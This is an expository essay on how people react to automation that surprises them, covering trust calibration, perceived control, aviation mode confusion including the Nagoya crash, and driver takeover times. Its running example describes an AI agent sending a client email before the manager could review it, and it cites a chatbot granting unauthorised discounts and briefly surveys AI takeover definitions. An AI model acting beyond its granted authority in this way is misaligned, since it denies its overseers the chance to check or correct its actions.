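# How people react when automated systems exceed expected performance and control

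## What counts as a machine exceeding expectations or control?

Human-automation interaction is the study of how people use, supervise and respond to machines that do work people once did themselves. The field developed around aircraft, ships and factories, and most of its classic studies examine why an operator missed a failure or misread what a machine was doing. But machines can also surprise people by doing well, as when they produce better work than anyone predicted, act more widely than their users intended, or finish before anyone can look. Such events can change people's trust, attention, confidence and feeling of being in charge, though these do not always change together.

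Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to deal with a client's complaint. (An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or changing files, as well as answering questions.) Within seconds, the agent sends the client a reply that the manager has not read. The reply is tactful, accurate and better than the one the manager would have written.

The manager may be surprised in three ways. The email is better than the manager predicted, but this judges performance against the manager's own forecast, and a colleague who had used the agent for a year might find nothing remarkable in it. The agent also sent the email, and whether that exceeded its authority depends on what the manager had permitted, which "deal with this" leaves unclear. Finally, the agent acted so fast that even a manager who had agreed to let it send replies, and expected good ones, would have had no chance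 to read this one and step in.

A system can perform unexpectedly well, overstep its authority, or act too fast for people to follow, and each can happen without the others. A translation program that produces a superb text and then waits has only exceeded expectations. Air Canada's customer chatbot overstepped its authority, without doing anything impressive, when it offered discounts that company policy did not allow. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists this case among its examples. A spam filter sorts messages far faster than its owner could follow, but the owner expects and wants this. Unexpectedly good performance calls for a new estimate of what the system can do, overstepped authority calls for clearer permissions, and excessive speed calls for a delay or a checkpoint.

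Some developer guidance already treats sending a message separately from writing it. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for agent developers from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, lists external communications with payments and deletions as high-stakes operations that need oversight. By that standard, the manager's agent should have stopped after writing the draft, however good it was.

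### Which part of the job the machine has taken over

Drafting and sending belong to different stages of a scheme that human-factors researchers have used for a quarter of a century. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) aims to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In the complaint case, these are collecting the client's messages and order history, working out what went wrong, deciding perhaps to apologise and offer a refund, and sending the email.

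The level of automation can differ from one function to the next. For the action of sending an email, an agent might leave it to the manager, send only after approval, send unless the manager objects within a minute, send and report afterwards, or send without reporting. An agent that drafts the email and waits already has a high level of automation in gathering, analysis and decision. Changing one setting so that it sends automatically makes it no more capable and leaves the email the same, but the manager can no longer correct the email before it is sent. A gain in capability and a loss of control are therefore separate changes, even when one software update brings both.

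Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it. The manager used to write replies and now has the different job of supervising a system that writes them.

The scheme is useful for stating what a machine has taken over, but it cannot establish how the person will react. Sheridan, who wrote it with two colleagues, remarked that people had taken published descriptions of levels of automation more seriously than anyone expected. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often do not match what observers see in real workplaces.

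### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is the reaction that researchers have studied most closely. In ordinary speech, the word can mean either a feeling or a behaviour. In *Trust in automation*, a review that draws on fields from sociology to neuroscience, Lee and See (2004) define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act or following its output.

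Lee and See place trust and reliance on a chain, taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Trust is an attitude based on beliefs about the system, and reliance is a behaviour that also depends on other influences. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on a system they don't trust very much, as when a manager with two hundred unanswered complaints lets the agent send its replies.

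Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for the ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, often caused by false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effects on human performance. Abuse matters in the email case because the fault may lie with someone who shipped the agent with automatic sending switched on, rather than with the manager's judgement.

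Lee and See distinguish appropriate from inappropriate trust by calibration, the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and undertrust (which Lee and See call "distrust") is trust that falls short of them. A simple example can use a person's belief about a system's accuracy in place of trust, though strictly trust is the attitude that such beliefs support.

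Suppose a user believes that a system is right 70% of the time. The system is right 95% of the time when sorting complaints by topic, so the user undertrusts it on that task by 25 percentage points. It is right only 40% of the time when judging whether a client has a legal claim, so the user overtrusts it there by 30 points. If six of every eleven requests are sorting tasks and the other five are legal ones, the system's overall accuracy is 70%. The user's belief then matches the overall accuracy even though it is far off for both kinds of task.

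Lee and See define functional specificity as the degree to which trust distinguishes between a system's separate functions. This user's trust has none. They define temporal specificity as the degree to which trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment, and resolution as how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A user whose estimate of a system's accuracy rose only from 68% to 72% while its true accuracy rose from 40% to 95% would have poor resolution. The manager most needs functional specificity, because an agent's skill at writing emails is rather weak evidence that it knows which ones should wait until morning.

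Whether poor calibration leads to poor reliance depends on how accurate the user would be without the system. Suppose a user follows whichever source seems more accurate, is right 60% of the time alone on both tasks, and believes the system is 70% accurate. This user follows the system on both tasks. That is a good choice on sorting, though it rests on a mistaken belief, but on the legal question it is misuse and causes 20 extra errors per hundred cases. A more expert user with the same belief, who is right 80% of the time alone, would ignore the system on both tasks. That is the correct choice on the legal question, but on sorting it is disuse and causes 15 extra errors per hundred cases.

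The cases behind these definitions are mostly failures. Lee and See open with an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft, and with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and then ran aground. Only their paper-mill operators, who rejected automated controllers and so put the benefits at risk, may have trusted a machine too little. Still, calibration covers both too much trust and too little. If a system improves overnight from 70% to 95%, a user whose trust was accurate yesterday and has not changed now trusts it too little. How far trust then rises with experience is an empirical question.

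Calibration is harder to measure than to define. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had a representative British sample of 418 people each judge 15 predictions from an AI system that classifies skin lesions. (XAI is explainable AI, which shows users some of the grounds for its output.) The researchers compared each person's ratings with the system's performance on the cases that person saw. Participants struggled to distinguish between their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. A trust score from a questionnaire may therefore be in large part a guess about accuracy. The researchers deliberately included both correct and incorrect predictions, so the finding concerns ordinary imperfect performance and cannot safely be applied directly to people whom a system has astonished.

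Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, raise a deeper objection. Calibration compares trust with a benchmark, which presupposes a right answer, a stable standard and a settled choice of goals. They imagine a hiker who follows correct advice about the shortest path, meets a storm on a stretch without shelter, and is hurt. The advice deserved trust about distance, but the hiker's safety also mattered. An AI system may also change what its user wants, which changes the benchmark for judging whether the trust was deserved. One reply is that calibration only needs a better mathematical treatment, grounded in statistical decision theory. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only when someone has already settled the decision problem.

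Their point seems right for the complaint email, where no marking scheme can establish that a reply is 95% correct, and where the agent's apology may persuade the manager that an apology was the aim all along. It has much less force for lesion classification or chess, where answers can be checked and calibration is a sound measure. Calibration is a looser metaphor for tasks without checkable answers.

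### Having control and feeling in control

Trust concerns what the system will do, whereas control concerns what the person can do about it. The psychological literature on control is crowded: Skinner (1996), in *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, analysed more than 100 terms. One of her two basic distinctions separates objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. (Her other one separates the agents, means and ends of control: roughly, who exerts it, through what, and to what result.)

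Actual control here means the influence a person has over what a system does and what results. Perceived control is the person's belief that they have such influence. The encyclopedia entry *Control, Perceived* divides that belief into contingency, the belief that the outcome is controllable at all, and competence, the belief that one has the skill to bring it about. One manager may think that nothing can stop the agent once it has started, while another may know that a stop command exists but not where to find it. Perceived control is low in both cases, but a visible stop button would help the first manager and a short lesson would help the second.

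Actual and perceived control can differ. If the email program holds every message for thirty seconds without the manager knowing, the manager has control but does not feel it. A more dangerous situation arises if the agent shows an "approve" button but sends the message whatever the manager clicks, because a person who feels in charge has little reason to look for a way to actually stop the system. Cloudflare's reasons for using approval steps include both oversight of high-stakes operations and the confidence users feel when they can approve critical actions. A well-made approval step provides both, but a designer could easily provide only the confidence.

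Perceived control is easily confused with sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing an action and its effects, and with self-efficacy, which is a person's belief that they can perform a task. The complaint email might affect all three differently. The manager could be quite sure of being able to switch the agent off, but feel no authorship when the client writes back with thanks, and begin to doubt their own ability to write a decent apology. Researchers who ask only "did you feel in control?" could miss the changes in sense of agency and self-efficacy.

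### What "loss of control" means

Writers on AI have used the phrase "loss of control" more dramatically. Chin and colleagues found that authors often use it without first defining control. Most of the definitions they review describe losing control of the AI itself, when human oversight fails to constrain a capable system and it acts outside its limits or resists attempts to rein it in. These discussions are usually about an AI takeover. Other authors describe a gradual process in which people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. Some critics object that humanity never had control in the first place.

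Chin and colleagues propose starting from the people. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided that the outcome is not certain anyway, as the sunrise is. Being in control has four requirements. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working control loop, which senses the situation, decides and intervenes. They also need "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way. Finally, the goals of the system's various parts must be compatible enough.

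In the email case, the agent that performs an unwanted action interferes with the intervention stage of the loop. The agent that is too fast exposes a shortage of variety, because Chin and colleagues count insufficient reaction time as a lack of capacity. Better-than-expected performance does not by itself break any of the four requirements, and may well help people get what they want.

Under their definition, people can also lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence become less able to do their work, even if every system involved stays within the limits its operators set. The definition improves on those that cover only runaway AI, but it is broad. It includes chatbots that break company policy, the decline of human skills and recommender systems that radicalise their users, and the meanings of "plausibly" and "reliably" depend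 on context. The paper is conceptual and offers no scale for scoring participants in an experiment.

From here on, "loss of control" therefore has the narrower meaning that a particular person or group loses actual influence over what a particular system does and what results. If people only believe or feel that this has happened, they have lost perceived control. The narrower meaning keeps two questions that Chin and colleagues insist on, which are who has lost control and at what level. The manager lost control of one email but not of the complaint, because the manager can still telephone the client, withdraw the offer or change the agent's settings. An employer who chose automatic sending and wanted fast replies may have lost no control at all.

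## Why do automated systems surprise the people who supervise them?

An automation surprise happens when a system does something its supervisor did not expect, or fails to do something the supervisor expected. The manager whose agent sent a reply without review experienced one, even though the reply was good. Much of the research on these surprises concerns airliners, whose automation can control nearly everything a normal flight requires while the pilots supervise.

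Cockpit automation works in modes. A mode is a setting that determines the system's current goal and how it responds to the next instruction, so the same turn of a knob can have different effects in different modes. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode a system is in, and so about what it will do next. It often leads to surprise, but supervisors can also be surprised when they read the mode correctly and misjudge what the system will do in it.

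### How a surprise develops

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain a simple example of such a surprise. An air traffic controller clears an aircraft to a higher altitude, and the pilot enters it. As the aircraft climbs towards the target, the automation switches itself into a mode for capturing that altitude, and a short label on the pilot's display begins to flash. At that moment the controller issues a new altitude, lower than the one the aircraft is passing through. The pilot enters the new altitude, but the system does not respond to it in capture mode, and the aircraft keeps climbing without levelling off.

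An automated system can surprise a pilot even when nothing has broken and the pilot entered the right numbers. It may change mode without a direct order, because of an earlier instruction and its own rules. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, call this an indirect mode change. It leaves the crew mistaken about what the automation is set up to do. Woods and Sarter argue that surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

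Woods and Sarter found that crews generally don't notice from the displays that the automation is doing something they didn't expect. They notice only when the aircraft does something visibly odd, such as flying past the point where it should have started its descent. By then there may be little time to recover.

The flashing label signaled the change, but a pilot could see it and still not understand its effect. Woods and Sarter argue that data can be available without being observable, because extracting its meaning can take too much mental work. To realize from the label that the next altitude entered will have no effect, a pilot must recall a rule that has no counterpart in manual flying.

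Woods and Sarter, building on earlier work by Wiener, list questions that pilots ask when they describe these incidents, and a mode label answers only some of them. A clear label would answer "What is it doing now?" but not "How did I get into this mode?" or the question of what the system will do next. A pilot who asks "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" already knows that something is wrong and needs a way to intervene.

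### What the studies of pilots found

Woods and Sarter based this account on their own studies during the 1990s. The first, *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation* (1992), examined the flight management system, a computer that can steer an aircraft along a route the pilots have programmed. It collected difficulties that pilots had reported and researchers had observed. Training gave pilots enough basic knowledge to operate the system, especially in standard situations. But they were surprised by mode changes they had not commanded, which occurred when the aircraft reached a target or when the system activated to protect the aircraft.

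Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, discuss that work together with an experiment on pilots' understanding and awareness of the same system. Both studies found that pilots became proficient in standard operations but, even after considerable experience on the line, had trouble tracking what the system was doing in certain situations and did not fully understand how its functions fitted together. Most of these difficulties involved automation that was working as designed, and Sarter and Woods concluded that opaque interfaces contributed to them.

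Mauro and colleagues later measured how uneven such knowledge is. They analysed questionnaires from 178 airline pilots, who each explained three of five surprising events in which the automation had worked properly. For the easiest event, in which an aircraft turns too late to join the radio beam that leads to the runway, 83% of pilots gave only acceptable explanations. That figure fell to 49% for the altitude-capture case, 29% for an aircraft that ignores a change of runway, and 21% for a programmed descent that misses its required altitudes. A pilot flying by hand could overshoot the beam for the same reasons, whereas the hardest cases depend on calculations that the system does not show.

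Flight hours, rank and experience with automation did not predict which pilots would do well. Captains, who averaged more than 10,000 hours, did no better than first officers, who averaged about 2,400. Some of the pilots may not have flown an aircraft that behaved as the questions described, which would lower the scores.

In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each pilot has about three such surprises a year. De Boer and Dekker (2017) later analyzed the same survey in *Models of Automation Surprise* and found that 90% of the events did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one damaged it. They estimated that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

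Safety reports give a more worrying picture, as expected, because pilots file them about problems. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, found 234 surprises in American airline crews' reports from 2012. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. More than half of the surprises came during arrival and approach, when controllers often change their instructions and pilots reprogram the automation to comply.

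Trippe and Mauro could identify what triggered the surprise in 213 cases. In 66% of them, the trigger was a pilot's inappropriate action. In about half of these pilot errors, the pilot was trying to follow a controller's instruction, and in another fifth the pilot was coping with an equipment problem. Only 28% of the errors had neither prompt. Automation or other equipment apparently triggered 24% of the 213 surprises, so the sample includes both actual malfunctions and correct but unexpected behaviour.

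### The accident at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines Flight 140 was flying the Airbus A300-600R by hand as it approached Nagoya, Japan, with 271 people on board. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) found no failure or malfunction of the aircraft that contributed to the accident.

At about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the go lever, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away, or "go around". The lever sits below the knob of the thrust levers and moves in the same direction as a hand reducing thrust. Thrust increased, and the flight director, which gives pilots steering guidance, changed to go-around mode. Within about five seconds the captain told the first officer that he had triggered the lever, then told him to "disengage it".

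Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the pilots switched on both autopilots. The commission could not determine which pilot did so, or whether the other one knew. It thought the pilots may have wanted help returning to the normal descent path, and had meant to select landing mode. On this aircraft, the landing-mode button does not cancel go-around mode. A pilot must first select other modes for both horizontal and vertical guidance. The autopilots therefore came on in go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb.

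Following the captain's instructions, the first officer was pushing the control wheel forward to descend. The wheel moves the elevators, hinged surfaces on the tail. But the autopilot controlled the horizontal stabiliser, the much larger surface to which the elevators are attached. While the first officer held the elevators nose-down, the autopilot moved the stabiliser nose-up from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees, close to its limit, in about 18 seconds. The first officer's efforts to descend were therefore taking the aircraft further from a configuration in which anyone could fly it normally.

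At first the two inputs roughly cancelled each other out. The first officer also reduced thrust, and the aircraft began to descend towards the path the crew wanted. The captain, who could see the runway, was probably judging the approach by looking outside. This made the problem especially hard to detect, because crews usually discover a surprise from the aircraft's behaviour, and for some seconds the aircraft seemed to be recovering.

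The first officer switched off the autopilots 44 seconds after triggering the lever, but the stabiliser stayed where the autopilots had left it. "I still cannot push it down," he told the captain. As the aircraft slowed and its nose rose, an automatic protection against stalling increased the thrust, which in that configuration pushed the nose up further. The captain took over, pushed the wheel fully forward and asked, "What's the matter with this?" He then decided to go around and added thrust. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed 100 seconds after the first slip, killing 264 of those on board.

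Neither pilot survived, so investigators had to infer from the recordings what the crew believed. The commission offered three possibilities for the captain's thinking. He may not have realised the autopilots were on. He may have known this but thought the first officer had cancelled go-around mode. Or he may have believed, perhaps from his experience on the Boeing 747, that a pilot could safely overpower the autopilot by hand. The A300 itself let pilots assist the autopilot with the wheel in some phases of an approach, which could have encouraged the same belief.

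Although the Nagoya crash is a standard example of mode confusion, the captain had read the mode display and twice reminded the first officer that go-around mode was still on. The crew seem not to have known how to leave the mode, what the autopilot would do if they pushed against it, or what position the stabiliser was in.

The cockpit gave the pilots little indication of what the stabiliser was doing. Two indicators and a pair of turning wheels showed its position, but they were not always in the pilots' view, and the cockpit was dark. Airbus had originally designed a warning that sounded whenever the stabiliser moved. The British regulator asked for changes because the warning sounded too much during automatic landings, and Airbus disabled it entirely whenever the autopilot was in command. The regulator's concern was reasonable, and Woods and Sarter also argue that a sound for every such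 movement may be excessive. They would prefer feedback that builds up as the automation nears the limit of its authority, or when human and machine are competing for the same control surface, both of which were happening at Nagoya.

Airbus also knew of the hazard. Similar conflicts between crew and autopilot had occurred in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993 Airbus issued a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode if a pilot pushed on the wheel with more than 15 kilograms of force and the aircraft was above 400 feet. The commission believed this would have prevented the dangerous configuration. But Airbus had labelled the modification "recommended" rather than "mandatory", without clearly explaining the reasons for it, and China Airlines planned to install it when the flight computers next needed repair.

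### Faulty monitoring or shared sensemaking?

The commission named twelve contributing factors, including the captain's inadequate judgement and the crew's poor coordination, as well as the position of the go lever, an unclear manual and the missing warning. FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya Airport* reported these findings as blaming both companies. Which factors deserve most attention depends partly on one's theory of surprise. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) describes two fundamentally different theories.

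The first concerns the individual's thinking. De Boer and Dekker's example is a model by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, in which an operator comes to trust a system too much because it keeps working. The operator becomes complacent, pays less attention to the relevant information, and loses track of the situation. The model compares how the operator divided their attention with how they should have divided it. The remedies it implies are training that makes people more resistant to complacency, and alerts or colleagues that catch what they miss. In De Boer and Dekker's reading, the model also leaves the operator with the blame.

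The second account, which Dekker favours, looks at how people and machines jointly make sense of events. In a model by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, a crew continually fits what it observes to what it expects. Surprise occurs when the two don't fit and the crew has to find another interpretation. This thinking is spread across pilots, displays and automation, so there is little point in examining the pilot's attention alone. The account treats a pilot's error as a symptom of weaknesses in the whole system. It supports making automation easier to understand and training crews with ambiguous and conflicting information.

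De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to test the two accounts and concluded that the second fitted better. Of 180 pilots who described their latest surprise, 59% reported no change in trust, whereas under the individual account a single contradiction may reduce trust considerably. Of those who said how the surprise was discovered, 89% had noticed it themselves, without an alert or a colleague. Pilots also blamed misunderstandings more often than overtrust or loss of awareness.

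This support is weaker than it looks. Pilots who are surprised three times a year have had plenty of time to adjust their trust, so another surprise may not change it. De Boer and Dekker concede that pilots may also prefer to remember catching the problem themselves. In the American safety reports, by contrast, controllers noticed 63% of the course deviations before the pilots did.

The evidence on causes is the weakest. Pilots gave "system malfunction" as a reason for 63% of the surprises, more than any other answer. De Boer and Dekker plausibly count these answers as misunderstandings, because certified aircraft systems seldom malfunction, but the pilots did not describe them that way. De Boer and Dekker also report a 12% share for overtrust, which is 38 of the 315 reasons given. Those 38 mentions amount to 21% of the 180 surprises, about the same as the 19% for lack of knowledge, if the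 19% is also a share of surprises.

The survey therefore doesn't settle the dispute, and I doubt any general survey could, because both accounts can be true of the same event. At Nagoya, the first officer did not promptly report the strong resistance he felt in the wheel, and the captain did not check whether go-around mode was off. Better habits might have helped in both cases. But telling the crew to watch the mode display more closely would have done little for a captain who had already read it, while the modification would probably have worked whatever the crew believed. The second account seems the better guide to prevention here, since a design change also protects later crews.

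Woods and Sarter warn that nothing improves if investigators merely replace "pilot error" with "designer error". Designers and managers also work under pressures, such as cost and compatibility with older aircraft, and changing what they build requires understanding those pressures.

### From autopilots to AI agents

None of these studies tested AI agents, so applying them to the manager's agent requires some inference. One kind of surprise, which Woods and Sarter call a mode error, carries over almost unchanged. It is an action that suits one mode of a system but not the mode the system is actually in. Suppose a colleague switched the agent from drafting replies to sending them last week, and the manager types "deal with this" expecting a draft. Clear labels and a notice of the change would help.

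Other surprises would happen even if the manager knew every setting. An autopilot may have many modes, but its makers can list them, so Mauro and colleagues can recommend teaching pilots what each mode controls, which data it uses, what target it pursues and what happens when it reaches that target. No one could write an equivalent list for an agent with access to email, payments and customer records. Asked to deal with a complaint, it might apologise, issue a refund, alter the client's account or write to the courier, depending on the wording of the request and what it finds in the files. Chin and colleagues call for enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which is much harder to ensure when nobody can predict the obstacles.

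The manager may also find out later than a pilot would, since a pilot is inside the aircraft when it climbs unexpectedly. An agent's email goes to someone else's inbox, so the client may be the first to notice a mistake, just as air traffic controllers were the first to notice most of the course deviations.

Woods and Sarter's main recommendation is to give people better ways to observe what machines are doing and will do next as the machines gain autonomy and authority. This recommendation does not depend on a machine having a list of modes. A complete log of an agent's actions would not be enough, because the manager would still have to work out which of several hundred lines mattered. A short notice that the agent is about to offer a refund would be more useful, if it arrives while the manager can still stop the offer. But notices for every trivial step would repeat the problem with the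 Airbus warning, which sounded so often that the manufacturer removed it.

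## What do people do in the first seconds after a surprise?

At Nagoya, the first officer switched off the autopilots 44 seconds after his slip. In that time the crew had to realise that the aircraft was not behaving as they thought, work out why, and respond. Psychologists and engineers who study pilots have tried to find out why this is so hard. They begin by separating two reactions that people often confuse.

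### Startle and surprise

Landman (2019), in a doctoral thesis on airline pilots, describes startle as a brief and largely physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a pistol shot. The first measurable responses begin within 10 to 20 milliseconds. People blink, tense the muscles of the face and neck, and stop what they were doing. They then check whether the threat is real, and the arousal fades if it isn't. If the threat is real, stress hormones speed up the heart and breathing, and irrelevant sights and sounds distract people more easily, which makes it harder for them to follow a plan or analyse a problem. In the 1960s and 1970s, Thackray found that a startling stimulus disrupted pilots' performance on a tracking task for at least 30 seconds.

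Surprise is a slower response than startle. It occurs when an event does not fit a person's understanding and is hard to explain, at least for a moment, and it makes people stop and investigate. Lightning can startle a crew that expects it while flying through a thunderstorm. An odd mode change can surprise a crew without making anyone flinch. A manager who finds that an agent has already sent an excellent reply is surprised, but has little reason to be startled.

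People need a way to calm down if startle causes most of the harm, but a way to make sense of what they are seeing if surprise does. Landman began the research under the title "Inducing startle response in flight crew" but came to think during the project that surprise deserved more attention.

### Noticing, explaining and acting

*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) presents a model of how pilots handle unexpected events. The model centers on frames, which are knowledge structures learned from experience. With a suitable frame, a pilot knows how a situation usually develops, what to look at and what to do, so routine flying takes little thought. When an event doesn't fit the frame, the pilot must notice the mismatch, adjust the frame or find another one (a step called reframing), and then act on it.

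People's frame can keep them from noticing a surprise because it guides how they read the evidence. Landman demonstrated this with non-pilots in two experiments, one in a simulator and one in a real aircraft. The researchers misled participants about which way the aircraft was tilting, then asked them to level it using the artificial horizon, the instrument that shows the tilt. Participants with a false expectation misread the instrument and steered the wrong way, and a few took a very long time to correct their first mistake. Stress also makes noticing harder by drawing attention to whatever is loudest or brightest, which may not be the instrument that matters.

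Finding a new explanation takes the most mental effort. A pilot has to hold several observations in mind and compare them with what different faults would produce, and stress takes up the working memory needed for this. The pilot may stay confused or settle on a new frame that is also wrong. In the model, the mismatch between frame and situation causes the confusion, and stress makes it harder to resolve. Tiredness, gaps in knowledge and poor displays have a similar effect, so a calm person can fail at this step too.

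People may also act before they have worked out what happened. Landman, Groen and colleagues argue in *Keep Calm and Reframe* that even a minor surprise can make people respond by reflex rather than analysis. This helps when the reflex suits the situation, as when a driver brakes for a shape in the road before recognizing it as a deer. But at Nagoya, pushing the control wheel forward, a natural way to make the aircraft descend, made matters worse.

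### An unexpected stall

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) tested how much surprise alone impairs a response that pilots already know. In an aerodynamic stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the standard recovery starts with lowering the nose. Twenty airline pilots, averaging almost 7,000 flight hours, first reviewed this procedure and practised it in a moving simulator. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice. A sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the simulator adjusted the trim to raise the nose without alerting the pilot.

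On one occasion, the pilots knew the stall would come as they crossed a landmark. On the other, they believed the experiment had moved on to a study of sensory illusions, and the stall began while they were looking away from the displays to rate their motion sickness. Some pilots faced the expected stall first, and others faced the unexpected one first. The table shows how many of the 20 pilots met each of the researchers' four criteria.

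| Part of the recovery | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off automatic thrust early | 11 | 6 |
| Began by lowering the nose | 16 | 6 |
| Responded promptly to stall warnings and prevented later ones | 10 | 5 |
| Used the trim to help lower the nose | 9 | 3 |

No pilot met more criteria when surprised, and five met three fewer. The average time to the first control input rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that the distraction may have caused some of this delay, since the pilots had to look back at their displays. The number of pilots who began by lowering the nose fell from 16 to 6. Distraction seems to explain this drop less fully, because the criterion concerns which action came first, not how soon.

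The pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 in the unexpected stall and 1.4 in the expected one. Their anxiety ratings did not differ significantly, and their heart rate rose by about 14 beats a minute both times. This fits the model, in which a mismatched frame can cause problems without much extra stress. One pilot reported having a different "mental image" of the coming task and needing to switch.

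Still, all 20 pilots recovered without approaching critical safety limits, and on average they lost only 186 feet more altitude when surprised. Many had failed some of the criteria even when they expected the stall, so thoroughly trained pilots might have coped better. Landman also reports that all 20 immediately tried to level the wings, against the procedure, whether or not they expected the stall, so the cause was probably habit rather than surprise.

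A more recent experiment gives startle the larger role. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, had 26 pilots fly eight simulated scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and a main display that went black. The pilots also heard a digit every two and a half seconds and had to click once if it was odd and twice if it was even. They rated their startle and surprise after each scenario. After adjusting for differences between pilots and between scenarios, the researchers found that answers were 49 milliseconds slower for each additional point on the five-point startle scale. Contrary to their hypothesis, they found no significant link between surprise and answer speed.

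Startle had a small effect. Even a four-point difference, the largest the scale allows, would slow the pilots' answers by only about a fifth of a second. The engine failure, which they had to counteract by hand, slowed their answers by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, separate from any effect of startle or surprise. Controlling the aircraft apparently took more of their attention than the shock did.

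These results conflict less than they seem to. A pilot can sort digits quickly while misunderstanding what is wrong with the aircraft, so Chen and colleagues may have missed the kind of harm that appeared in the stall experiment. They suspect that their events needed too little reframing to slow anyone down. They also found that pilots with more flight hours slowed down less, whereas Mauro and colleagues found that flight hours did not predict who could explain a surprise. Experience may help people keep working during a shock without helping them much to understand it.

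### Taking over from a machine

The pilots in the stall experiment were already flying by hand. A supervisor taking over from automation may have the further problem of being what researchers call "out of the loop", which means having lost track of a process because a machine has been running it.

A driver who has been steering for ten minutes knows the car's speed, the distance to the car in front and whether a lorry is coming up behind. If the car has been driving itself while the driver read messages, the driver may know none of this and must find it out before choosing between braking and changing lanes. In Landman's model, the driver has an old frame and must replace it before acting well. Someone can be out of the loop after two minutes without losing any driving skill. Skill loss is a different problem and takes much longer to develop.

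Landman points out that the situations automation cannot handle are typically unforeseen and complex, and that they may come after long periods of automated flight. Pilots then have to switch suddenly from a passive role to an active one, and do the hardest part of the job when they know least about the current state of the flight.

Researchers have studied this handover most often in cars that drive themselves under some conditions and ask the driver to take over when they reach their limits. They usually measure take-over time from the car's request, or from the hazard itself, until the driver starts to intervene. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Average times were shorter when the situation was urgent, when drivers were not holding a device or doing a visual task, and when the request came as a sound or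 vibration rather than only visually. Drivers were also faster if they had already taken over once in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect.

Take-over time varies with urgency, so it is not simply a physical limit. Drivers with plenty of time may check the mirrors first, which is right but makes them look slow. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. The effect of earlier experience is more worrying. People in an experiment soon learn that the car will ask for help, so averages that include repeated takeovers probably make drivers look better prepared than they would be for their first one on a real road.

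The type of side task matters because some tasks compete directly with driving. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, sorts the demands of side tasks into visual, auditory, motor and mental. A driver typing on a phone must look up, put the phone down and stop thinking about the message, whereas one listening to the radio already has their eyes and hands free.

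Averages can also mislead designers. Zhang and colleagues found that average take-over time and its variability were strongly related, so conditions that slow the typical driver also tend to widen the differences between drivers. If drivers take three seconds on average and the car warns them five seconds before it reaches a stationary lorry, the average driver has two seconds to spare. But if one driver in twenty needs six seconds, one in twenty will hit the lorry. Martens and Zhang (2020) note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual times could be much longer than the averages in the meta-analysis, and that collisions come from the outliers.

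The meta-analysis measured how soon drivers took over, not how well they drove afterwards. A driver can grab the wheel at once and still steer into an occupied lane. A driver who has touched the controls has begun to act, but may not yet understand what is happening.

In the stall experiment, the pilots took about 22 seconds after their first control input to stop the descent when the stall was unexpected and 23 seconds when it was expected, a difference that was not statistically significant. But their technique was much worse when they were surprised. A researcher who recorded only times would have found a late start followed by an apparently normal recovery.

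### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The official records of two disasters show the same difficulties outside the laboratory. In both, a machine did the wrong thing, and in the second it also acted far too fast for people to follow. Neither machine performed better than expected, so these cases are evidence of how people respond to failure.

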